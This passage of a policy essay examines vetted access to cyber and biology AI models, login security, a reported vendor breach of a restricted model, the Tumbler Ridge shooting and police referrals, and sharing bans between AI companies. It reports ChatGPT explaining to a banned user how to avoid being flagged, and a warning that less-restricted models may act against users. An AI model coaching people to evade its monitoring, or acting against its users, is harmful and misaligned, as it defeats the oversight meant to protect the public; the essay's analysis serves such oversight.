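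One of OpenAI's examples shows why it restricts Red. OpenAI asked the models for code that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief could use such code to take over people's accounts.

Members at every level remain subject to monitoring, usage policies and some refusals. Under the contract for organisations, the customer promises that its application is true and agrees to report any changes. The customer may give access only to its own staff, for approved work. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion without a refund. If anyone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI, without the usual limit on liability. This apparently applies even if the credentials were stolen, which gives customers a strong reason to guard them but is also a serious risk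 for a small firm.

### Why members need a hardware key

A criminal who can't pass the vetting can try to steal the account of someone who passed. The thief then gets the permissive model, and any investigation starts with the victim. Stronger vetting makes each approved account more valuable to steal, so login security has to improve too.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) required individual members with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection from June 1. On September 1, OpenAI extended the requirement to all individual members and required a hardware-backed passkey, though its help pages gave existing members until October 1. Members who don't comply return to standard access.

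A passkey protects against fake login pages, which can easily capture a password. When the user registers a physical key, the key creates a secret number and gives OpenAI a matching public number. At each login, OpenAI sends a random challenge, the key signs it with the secret number, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public number. The signature is valid only for the real site's address, so a fake page can't reuse it. Many people store passkeys in software that copies them between devices, but OpenAI requires at least one passkey that can't be copied off its physical key.

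Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the ID check, which connects a person to an account once, from the passkey, which protects every later login. Neither stops a member from lending someone the key, or malicious software from using a session the member has already opened.

The requirement can also lock honest members out of their accounts. OpenAI's support staff can't restore an account if its owner loses every login method and recovery key. Members who let their security settings lapse must pass the identity check again, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will readmit them.

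### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced in April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

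Since June, Anthropic has released its most capable models in pairs, with Fable for the public and Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. When Fable's classifiers detect a restricted request, they pass it to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the company had begun letting Fable search for vulnerabilities but would still redirect requests for penetration testing and exploit writing.

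The safeguards measurably reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the difference, though chance may explain some of it.

Security researchers apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The program also reduces the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models, and since October it has had three tiers:

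| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations that attack systems with permission | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| What the models help with | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, developing exploits | High-risk tests of critical systems |
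| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

Applicants must also state that they have certain security controls. Red Team organisations, for example, need background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. From December 15, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins and forbids long-lived API keys. Thieves used such keys in several of the attacks on other customers.

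Anthropic gives individual researchers more access than OpenAI does. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model, for defensive work. OpenAI reduces refusals for individuals only on somewhat older models, though it says it is working to do the same on its Astra model. Anthropic's approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of the program.

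Organisations that are temporarily exempt from data retention can remain exempt when they use the program internally. The exemption is harder to justify in the program than for ordinary Fable customers, because members' models may write exploits.

### A hospital's contractor and an impostor

Suppose a three-person company tests the security of small hospitals and wants Red Team Access to Claude. A criminal who wants to break into hospitals applies too, claiming to run a similar company. Anthropic lets established firms use evidence such as a recognised accreditation, but these applicants have none, so they have to meet its requirements for smaller firms:

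| What Anthropic asks for | The contractor | The criminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity of the person applying | Passes | May pass, since a criminal can have a genuine ID |
| A business registration at least a year old | Has one | Fails with a new company, but not with an old one |
| Public information about its services | Has a website | A website is cheap |
| At least two testers with offensive security certificates | Can link to the issuers' records | Needs two people whose names match real records |
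| A recent contract, test report or client reference | Can supply one from a hospital | Has no real client to confirm the work |

The certificates and the client are the best way to tell the two applicants apart, because that evidence comes from outsiders with no reason to help the criminal. The contract is weaker evidence than a reference, since Anthropic lets applicants black out parts of it, and those may be the parts Anthropic would need to check. A reviewer could call the hospital on its published number and ask whether it hired the company, which would take a few minutes and expose an impostor who had invented the job.

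The contractor then needs a second approval, because the hospital is a client and ordinary membership covers only a company's own systems. The application must describe the service and name a company officer who takes responsibility for it. Anthropic allows the contractor to send the hospital a finished report but does not allow the hospital's staff to use the model.

A criminal rejected for a higher tier might still get Defense Access, which requires much less proof. Anthropic gives it to applicants for the higher tiers if they qualify for it. The criminal would still face restrictions on writing exploits, but could get more help confirming that a flaw is real.

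These checks could also exclude an honest contractor who works alone or started the business eight months ago. Neither fact suggests bad intentions, and a small hospital may well hire one. Anthropic could accept a confirmed client in place of the second tester, which would help the honest contractor much more than the impostor.

OpenAI's process is harder for applicants to predict because the company doesn't publish a comparable list of acceptable evidence. It asks organisations about their security work and intended use. Members can test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they can't share Daybreak with clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate arrangement that lets approved security companies use the models on behalf of their customers.

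Neither company's basic approval is limited to particular targets. The hospital lets the contractor test the hospital's servers, but the model may give equally useful advice about someone else's. A provider could ask members to register the systems and dates of each test, then investigate requests that don't match. This would add paperwork and show the provider which clients were having their defences tested, so it seems worthwhile only for the most dangerous work.

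### Access through an insider

The best-known breach of restricted access bypassed the vetting process. A small group communicating on Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located, using leaked information about Anthropic's earlier practices, as Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

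The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Stricter checks on Glasswing members wouldn't have kept the group out, because it got in through the vendor. Anthropic's contractors therefore need the same scrutiny as its customers.

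Neither company appears to have reported a vetted member using restricted access to attack someone. That is encouraging, but the programs are new and members have legitimate reasons to make alarming requests. As a made-up example, suppose Anthropic approves 500 organisations for Red Team Access, with an average of 40 users each. If one user in 5,000 misuses it each year, there will be four cases a year. Background checks and limits on the number of users should reduce the risk, but only monitoring can reveal an employee who passed every check and later began misusing the access.

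A trustworthy user can also cause harm by accident, which vetting does not prevent. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards may be misaligned and act against their users' wishes. It recommends running them in isolated environments and having a separate check on risky actions.

### Whether defenders get a useful head start

The argument for giving defenders these capabilities first is that attackers will eventually get them, perhaps from another company or a downloadable model. If defenders have them a few months earlier, they can find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit, but they lose that chance if developers refuse everyone access.

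The models do find flaws. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed the problem. The same model found that the core of one popular operating system had more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of the machine. The chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps said that in less than a day the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort.

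But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Suppose vetted researchers find 1,000 flaws in a program and its maintainers can fix 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model six months later, 400 flaws will remain. Admitting more researchers would only add to the backlog, but doubling the speed of repairs would fix all 1,000 flaws in five months. Money and staff for maintainers may therefore matter more than additional access. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations alongside Glasswing, compared with its $100 million in model credits.

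The clearest figures on fixed vulnerabilities come from products that scan code and suggest fixes. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, then using the publicly available Opus 4.8, helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI said in April that its similar product, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing over 3,000 serious flaws. A product that proposes patches without letting customers direct the model freely could give many small organisations much of the defensive benefit at less risk.

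Mythos is not far ahead of the next-best Claude model. It scored 89.6% on Anthropic's test of rediscovering known flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. A vetted researcher who could use only Opus would lose some capability but keep most of it.

### The public model still has to refuse

Mythos and Fable are the same model, so a technique that bypasses Fable's safeguards would give an unvetted attacker much of what Mythos offers and undermine the vetting of Mythos users. Anthropic reported that its own tests and outside testing of Fable 5.1 had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. That is reassuring about known techniques, but the Amazon researchers' discovery in June shows that such a judgment can change quickly.

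OpenAI's specialised models have extra training, which seems to avoid this problem but adds less ability than their name suggests. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at some exploit tasks, while the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at writing vulnerability reports and, in the standard setting, at a harder exploit test. The public model therefore already has much of the dangerous skill, and its refusals and filters restrict its use.

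Trusted access can still make refusals easier to get right. Without it, customers press the company to loosen its rules for everyone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Once those defenders have trusted access, the company can be stricter with anonymous users. Researchers whom the program rejects are then worse off, because the stricter rules apply to them too.

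### Who gets left out

In April, OpenAI named 17 companies that had joined its program. All were American, eight were banks or investment firms, and five were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) also described grants to smaller security companies. Later partners included the French firm Capgemini and Britain's NCC Group. Still, organisations with money and connections got access first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, so AI companies now help decide which security firms succeed.

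Independent researchers can get defensive access from both companies, but neither offers them a normal way to apply for its offensive tiers. Foreign researchers may face further limits. Daybreak isn't available in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal including the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could force it to share access, and customers in the military, intelligence or police. Some of these concerns are sensible, but they penalise applicants for their government's laws rather than for their own conduct. The US government's role in Specialized Access also makes it awkward to use for protecting another country's power grid, especially after the June order cut off every foreign user overnight.

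In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. Anthropic has since done better on published criteria, but recourse remains poor at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's applicants can try again after seven days, while OpenAI's verification decisions are final and unexplained, as they are in its checks on API users. OpenAI once removed individual Blue members because of an error in its own verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of readmission. It could at least have restored members whose original evidence was sound.

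OpenAI wrote in April that it wasn't appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but its contract gives it sole discretion. The companies have good reason to keep the power to cut off access quickly, but they don't need the final word on who deserves it. An independent reviewer could hear appeals within a few days while the restriction stayed in place. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing.

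### Programs for biologists

Biologists have had to wait longer than security researchers for trusted access. Fable 5 passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. The company has since reduced false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%, but that mainly helps students, patients and doctors.

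Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers a version of Mythos suited to professional research. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations at first. With Mythos 5.2, it invites life scientists to apply. It hasn't published participation figures or criteria as detailed as those for security researchers. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

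Biologists excluded from the Mythos program could miss valuable help. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. But on a later protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. For this kind of work, better rules about what Opus may answer could help more scientists than adding a few places to the Mythos program.

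Vetting is also less informative in biology. The virologists on the covert platform that Anthropic found in May appear to have been real scientists, so their degrees would have counted in their favour. It is harder to establish what their institute does and who controls it. A hospital that consents to a test of its own server bears much of the risk, but a dangerous virus that escapes from an experiment harms people who never agreed to it, even if a biosafety committee did. That justifies keeping the biology programs stricter, though a university lab without a commercial contract isn't necessarily less safe than a company with one.

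### Researchers who test the models themselves

Neither security program clearly protects people who study whether a model's own safeguards work. These testers may send hundreds of harmful requests in different forms to see which succeed. In the logs, they look like criminals trying to get past the safeguards, and a provider may ban them before they can report what they found.

Government testers get access to models more easily than independent evaluators, who have to negotiate for it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to official institutes in the United States and Britain so they could test its abilities and safeguards. RUSI points out that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that evaluators will need more access as models improve.

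*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a legal safe harbour, which would commit companies not to sue people for good-faith safety research, and a technical one, which would protect those researchers from account suspensions. Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics.

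Criminals could also claim to be testers, so a provider could ask testers to register their account and the subject of their study beforehand, keep harmful results private and report serious problems promptly. It could still pause an account that went beyond the registered study, but a person would have to review the case before any ban. The provider should not require registration for every test, because it could then treat testers differently from ordinary users. Researchers who lose their accounts after testing without registering should be able to recover them by showing their plans and records.

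## After a ban: second accounts, police and rival companies

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months before the shooting without telling the police. After the ban, she used a second account.

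An automated system flagged her first account in June 2025 because she was describing scenarios involving gun violence, according to Mother Jones (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company found a violation and closed the account but didn't find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a police referral.

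About a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the review team had recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that allegation.

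OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company found that account only after the police had released her name, and then shared the account with the police. Something in the account must have connected it to her, but perhaps OpenAI's system didn't compare that information automatically.

A journalist who read large parts of both accounts described them publicly in September. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban, and that it explained why OpenAI had flagged her and how to avoid being flagged again. She kept using the second account until the day of the attack. OpenAI hasn't answered the journalist's question about whether its systems ever flagged that account. OpenAI needs better detection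 if they didn't, and more or better reviewers if they did. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages.

The ban closed the attacker's account but didn't change her intentions, and she soon had access to ChatGPT again through a second account. Unless OpenAI linked the two accounts, a reviewer looking at the second one wouldn't have seen the conversations that had alarmed the staff in June.

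British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one call to the police could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but the police already knew about her. Mother Jones reports that officers went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and that at one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them. Those weren't the guns she used in the attack. She had also been hospitalised involuntarily. A report from OpenAI would have given the police new information about her interest in shootings, but nobody can know whether they would have acted on it.

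### What OpenAI and Canada changed

In the letter, O'Leary promised a direct contact at OpenAI for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and further work on the referral criteria. OpenAI had already loosened those criteria, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI referred them to the police. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

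OpenAI's letter, dated 16 days after the attack, says the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the more flexible rules were in force before February, OpenAI could have referred the attacker to police in time by rechecking its old bans. But British Columbia's premier, David Eby, understood from OpenAI that the changes had come too late, according to CP24 (2026).

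In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). The request was sensible, because a new threshold doesn't affect old cases unless somebody reopens them. Solomon also said OpenAI would involve Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing when it reviewed high-risk Canadian users. Engadget could not establish whether the company had agreed to the retrospective review (*Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*, 2026).

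Canada's AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But OpenAI refused to give British Columbia's government the attacker's chat history and is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

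OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. When it bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

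In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause their accounts if this happens repeatedly. It also restricted what ChatGPT tells users of any age about past mass attacks (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Users have less reason to open a second account after a pause than after a ban, so OpenAI is more likely to keep their whole history in one place. But a pause would be a poor response to someone who is about to attack.

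### When to tell the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI also didn't break the referrals down by outcome, so outsiders can't calculate how many were false alarms.

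At that rate, OpenAI would refer about 800 people a year to police, or roughly one in a million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, around 300 times as many as its police referrals over a similar period. This is partly because images of child abuse are illegal in themselves and software can match many of them to known files, whereas describing a shooting is usually legal, and novelists, students and frightened parents all do it.

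Most referrals to the police would probably be false alarms even if OpenAI were very good at identifying attackers. Suppose that 20 of the 800 people it refers in a year would otherwise have attacked somebody. That would be an impressive result, but the other 780 would be false alarms. If OpenAI lowered its threshold, referred 8,000 people and found 30 attackers, the ten additional attackers would come with 7,190 additional false alarms, or 719 each. If the police stopped one in five of the attackers they heard about, they would investigate about 3,600 more harmless people for each additional attack they prevented.

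Whether that is worth it depends on what an investigation involves. Many people would accept 3,600 quiet conversations with a trained officer to prevent another Tumbler Ridge. Sending armed police to the homes of 3,600 distressed people would be harder to justify, because some of those visits could end in injury or death. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI defended its silence with a similar argument, that "over-enforcement" could harm young people if officers turned up unannounced. The argument is stronger in countries where the police persecute dissidents or gay people.

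If over-reporting leads people to expect that ChatGPT will report them, some will stop mentioning their violent thoughts, and the company will lose the chance to steer them towards help. Michael German, a former FBI agent quoted by Mother Jones, warned that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that police often respond badly to the reports.

Eby wants a national minimum threshold for reporting users to the police because he doesn't trust AI companies to set their own. A common rule would at least stop a company from gaining customers by promising never to report them. But if the law punished companies only for failing to report, they would send the police anything that might later look bad. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor private conversations on a large scale, and that it is a last resort, used only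 when harm is already close. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should be more open instead. Openness alone wouldn't have stopped the attack, but legislators need to know what happened after the existing referrals to choose a sensible threshold.

A threat assessment team may be a better first contact than a patrol officer. These teams combine mental health and police expertise and collect information from schools, families and employers before deciding what to do. In Tumbler Ridge, a team could have considered the flagged conversations together with the hospital stay, the fire and the confiscated guns, while OpenAI sees only what a user types. But not every town has such a team, and OpenAI can contact one only if it knows roughly who and where the user is.

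Companies can also alert parents. Since July, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. This is much less drastic than calling the police, but it may be inadequate or even dangerous when the family is the target.

None of these options helps if the company never reads the conversation. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, and OpenAI largely can't see their conversations. One threat assessment specialist described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots to Mother Jones, and most of them concerned possible violence at work. Employers may be able to read conversations on their business plans and could run their own checks, but employees would have good reason to dislike that.

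### When a banned user goes to a competitor

The Tumbler Ridge attacker came back to OpenAI after it had banned her. She could also have gone to a competitor, which wouldn't have known about the ban. A Canadian law enforcement source suggested to Mother Jones that OpenAI had been limiting its own risk by cutting ties and letting the person use another chatbot. That is speculation about motive, but a ban does reduce the company's legal exposure, even if the danger to the public stays the same.

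OpenAI has found people using several models for one operation. After a ban, they can keep using the accounts they already have with other companies. OpenAI's April policy provides for contacting the police, parents and, for adults in distress, a contact chosen by the user, but it doesn't mention warning other AI companies.

In April 2026 it emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They don't appear to have created a shared list of banned customers, and the arrangement isn't designed to deal with individuals who threaten violence.

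They also share information about other kinds of misuse, at least case by case. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan political posts, and Anthropic warned other AI companies about the dating apps and the virologists' platform. Neither the Forum nor its members seem to have announced that the April arrangement now covers such cases generally.

Doubts about antitrust law have limited this exchange of information. Competitors may generally warn each other about a method of attack, but an agreement not to serve a particular customer can be an illegal boycott. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Distillation is a harder case, because the accused company often competes with the companies sharing the information. If three American developers agreed to shut out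 a start-up they suspected of copying them, the start-up could reasonably ask whether they were protecting their market share rather than the public.

The safest arrangement is for companies to share evidence and decide separately whom to ban. The government could help by stating which kinds of evidence companies may exchange. A warning about someone planning a shooting should be easy to approve, since it has nothing to do with prices or market share.

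### What one company could tell another

Suppose OpenAI bans a man for planning an attack and wants Anthropic to know. It could send his details, a coded version of them, or a description of his behaviour:

| What OpenAI sends | What Anthropic learns | Whom it can catch | Whom it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact identifiers, such as an email address, phone number or card | The details of everyone on the list, including people who have never used Claude | People who reuse the same details | People with new details |
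| Hashed identifiers | Which of its own customers are on the list, if the hashing is secure | People who reuse the same details | People with new details, or the same details written differently |
| Behaviour patterns, such as a repeated prompt | Usually nothing about a named person | New accounts using a known method | People whose behaviour is individual or looks ordinary |

Exact identifiers are the easiest to use and reveal the most. Anthropic would learn that a particular person had used ChatGPT and that OpenAI considered him dangerous, even if he never opened a Claude account. They can also point to the wrong person. Phone companies reassign old numbers, families share internet addresses, and a thief's use of a stolen card would put the card's owner on the list.

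Anthropic could compare the hashed codes with its own customers' details, but plain hashing protects phone numbers especially poorly. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all in seconds, so anyone with the list could recover the numbers. The Forum could prevent this by running the comparison itself with a secret key that changes the codes, and by limiting how many lookups each company makes. A technique called private set intersection goes further by letting two companies find the entries their lists share without either one seeing the rest.

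Good hashing solves much of the privacy problem, but it doesn't help companies catch more people. If the man opens a Claude account with a new email address and phone number, neither hash will match. A verified identity document would be much harder to replace, but few chatbot users have provided one. Personhood credentials would make sharing even harder, because each company would see a different pseudonym for the same person.

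Companies can use shared behaviour patterns to find accounts without identifiers. If Anthropic finds a prompt that thousands of distillation accounts repeat and shares it, OpenAI can search its own traffic for that prompt and find even accounts that opened yesterday. This method suits distillation, spam and automated hacking. It is much less useful for finding one angry teenager, whose conversations don't follow a template. A broad description such as "asks about past shootings" would match many harmless people. The companies would also have to keep the patterns secret from the people they are trying to catch.

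Sharing patterns would therefore be a good first step against organised misuse. Companies would share hashed identifiers only for people whom a human reviewer has judged dangerous. Sharing exact details seems justified only in an emergency, when the police need them more than a rival company does.

### Lantern and the list of terminated merchants

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026) cites an existing scheme, Lantern, to support its point that stopping online predators requires many organisations to coordinate. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched Lantern in 2023. Members share signals such as email addresses, usernames and the hashes of abusive images. Each company treats a signal as a lead, investigates it and applies its own rules.

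Lantern has helped companies use each other's evidence to find abuse they had missed. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega supplied web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, profiles and pages. The number doesn't show how many removals were mistaken or how many offenders soon came back.

AI companies shouldn't expect the same success with violence. A link to a collection of abusive images is strong evidence, and the next company can check it. A report that someone talked about a shooting on ChatGPT gives Anthropic much less to check, particularly if the person uses Claude only for homework.

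Card companies offer a harsher model. When a bank stops processing a shop's card payments for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed charges, it must add the shop to a Mastercard database called MATCH. Other banks have to check the database before they accept a new shop. They may accept a listed shop, but many refuse. An entry lasts five years. Mastercard doesn't verify it, and generally only the bank that made it can correct it.

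MATCH makes it much harder for a dishonest merchant to move from bank to bank, which is what AI companies would want from a shared list. But Mastercard doesn't appear to publish figures on how much fraud the list prevents or how many entries are wrong. An honest shop may learn that it was listed only when another bank turns it down, and it then has to persuade the bank that listed it to admit a mistake.

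### When one company's mistake spreads

A shared blocklist removes the protection people get when several companies judge them separately. Suppose three AI companies each wrongly ban one honest user in 1,000, and 100 million honest people use all three. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that one person loses all three accounts is one in a billion, so this probably happens to nobody. If a ban by one company automatically applies at the other two, about 300,000 people lose all three accounts.

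In practice, different companies' mistaken bans aren't independent. A novelist who writes about murder might trigger similar classifiers at every company, so some people would lose several accounts even without a shared list. Automatic exclusion would still make this problem much worse. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If it had shared all its bans immediately, many of the people wrongly banned would have had to recover their accounts at every other company too.

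Restricting what goes on the list helps the most. Suppose the companies share only 5,000 cases a year, each involving serious harm that a person has confirmed, and 2% of those are wrong. That puts 100 innocent people on the list instead of hundreds of thousands. Each entry should give the type of misuse and the strength of the evidence, since "resold access" and "planned an attack" call for very different responses. If the receiving company must also find its own evidence before banning anyone, most of those 100 people keep their accounts. They would still face closer monitoring without having done anything wrong, but that is a much smaller harm than a ban.

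An expiry date on a warning limits how long a mistake can last, but also how long the warning can protect people. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so a 90-day warning would have expired by then. MATCH's five-year period seems too long for a remark typed into a chatbot at 17. For warnings about serious violence, one year, renewable only with new evidence, would be a reasonable starting point. Entries for phone numbers and internet addresses should expire sooner, because these may soon belong to somebody else.

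Appeals are harder to get right, because a person may not know that a warning exists and the company that received it can't judge evidence it hasn't seen. The company that issued the warning should therefore tell the person about it when announcing the ban, unless doing so would endanger someone or damage a police investigation. If it later reverses the ban, every company that received the warning should have to delete it within a day or so. An independent reviewer should hear disputed cases, since the company that issued the warning has little incentive to admit its mistakes.

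For resale or distillation, the companies could wait until the appeal is over before sharing a name, because a few weeks' delay does little harm. When someone may be planning an attack, they would have to share the name before the appeal is over and correct mistakes afterwards. That is acceptable only if the other company has a person review the account instead of closing it automatically.

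## What bank identity and money-laundering rules have achieved

AI companies are still deciding whom to check, when to call the police and what to tell each other about banned users. The law has required banks to check and report customers for decades, so there is much more evidence about how such controls work there. These requirements are meant to stop money laundering, which means disguising the origin of criminal money so that criminals can use it. The rules have helped investigators build cases, but researchers have found little sign that they have reduced laundering.

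### From opening an account to closing it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a group of governments founded in 1989, sets the international standards. Governments turn them into national law and can punish banks that break it. FATF assesses governments and can blacklist countries that do badly. More than 180 countries have committed to the standards, according to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games*. The main American law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has expanded several times.

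Suppose a company that imports furniture wants an account at an American bank. The bank would go through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the company and its beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. Criminals often hide behind a shell company, which has no real business but can hold a bank account.
2. It asks what the company does and what payments to expect, then rates the risk. Regular payments to a furniture factory suggest a low risk. Arriving with a suitcase of cash is legal, but the bank should ask where the money came from.
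3. It monitors the account, mostly with software, for transactions that don't fit.
4. It reports cash transactions over $10,000, and anything suspicious, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It may not tell the customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report.
5. It can close the account if it considers the risk too high, without proving that the customer committed a crime.

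FATF calls for a "risk-based approach", in which riskier customers get more scrutiny. If banks and other firms followed it, a customer who looked like a corrupt official would face more checks than a consultant from Norway.

### Asking thousands of firms for an untraceable company

Findley and colleagues posed as customers to test whether company-formation agents, the businesses that set up shell companies for clients, ask for identification. FATF's standards require that authorities be able to find out who owns a company, but they often can't unless the agent asked for identification.

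In 2010 and 2011, the researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 requests in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company and confidentiality, and nearly all asked what identity documents the agent required. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email, so any difference in replies beyond chance came from the wording.

In the low-risk version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

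The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant only if the agent required a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 22% of replies, the agent required no identification, and in another 26% the agent asked for weaker proof or did not require certification.

Anonymous companies were hardest to get in tax havens and easiest in rich countries, the opposite of what most policymakers expected. On average, a customer would have to approach about 25 agents in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for any ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than eight in rich ones. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. American incorporation services were easier to use anonymously than those of any other country except Kenya. Only ten replies in the main American sample asked for certified documents.

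Tax havens had been under international pressure to clean up, while the United States didn't license its agents. Several countries that regulated agents had near-perfect records. This is the study's most encouraging result, because it suggests that identity checks can work when someone makes sure firms carry them out.

The results by type of customer were less encouraging. These are the shares of all emails outside the main American sample:

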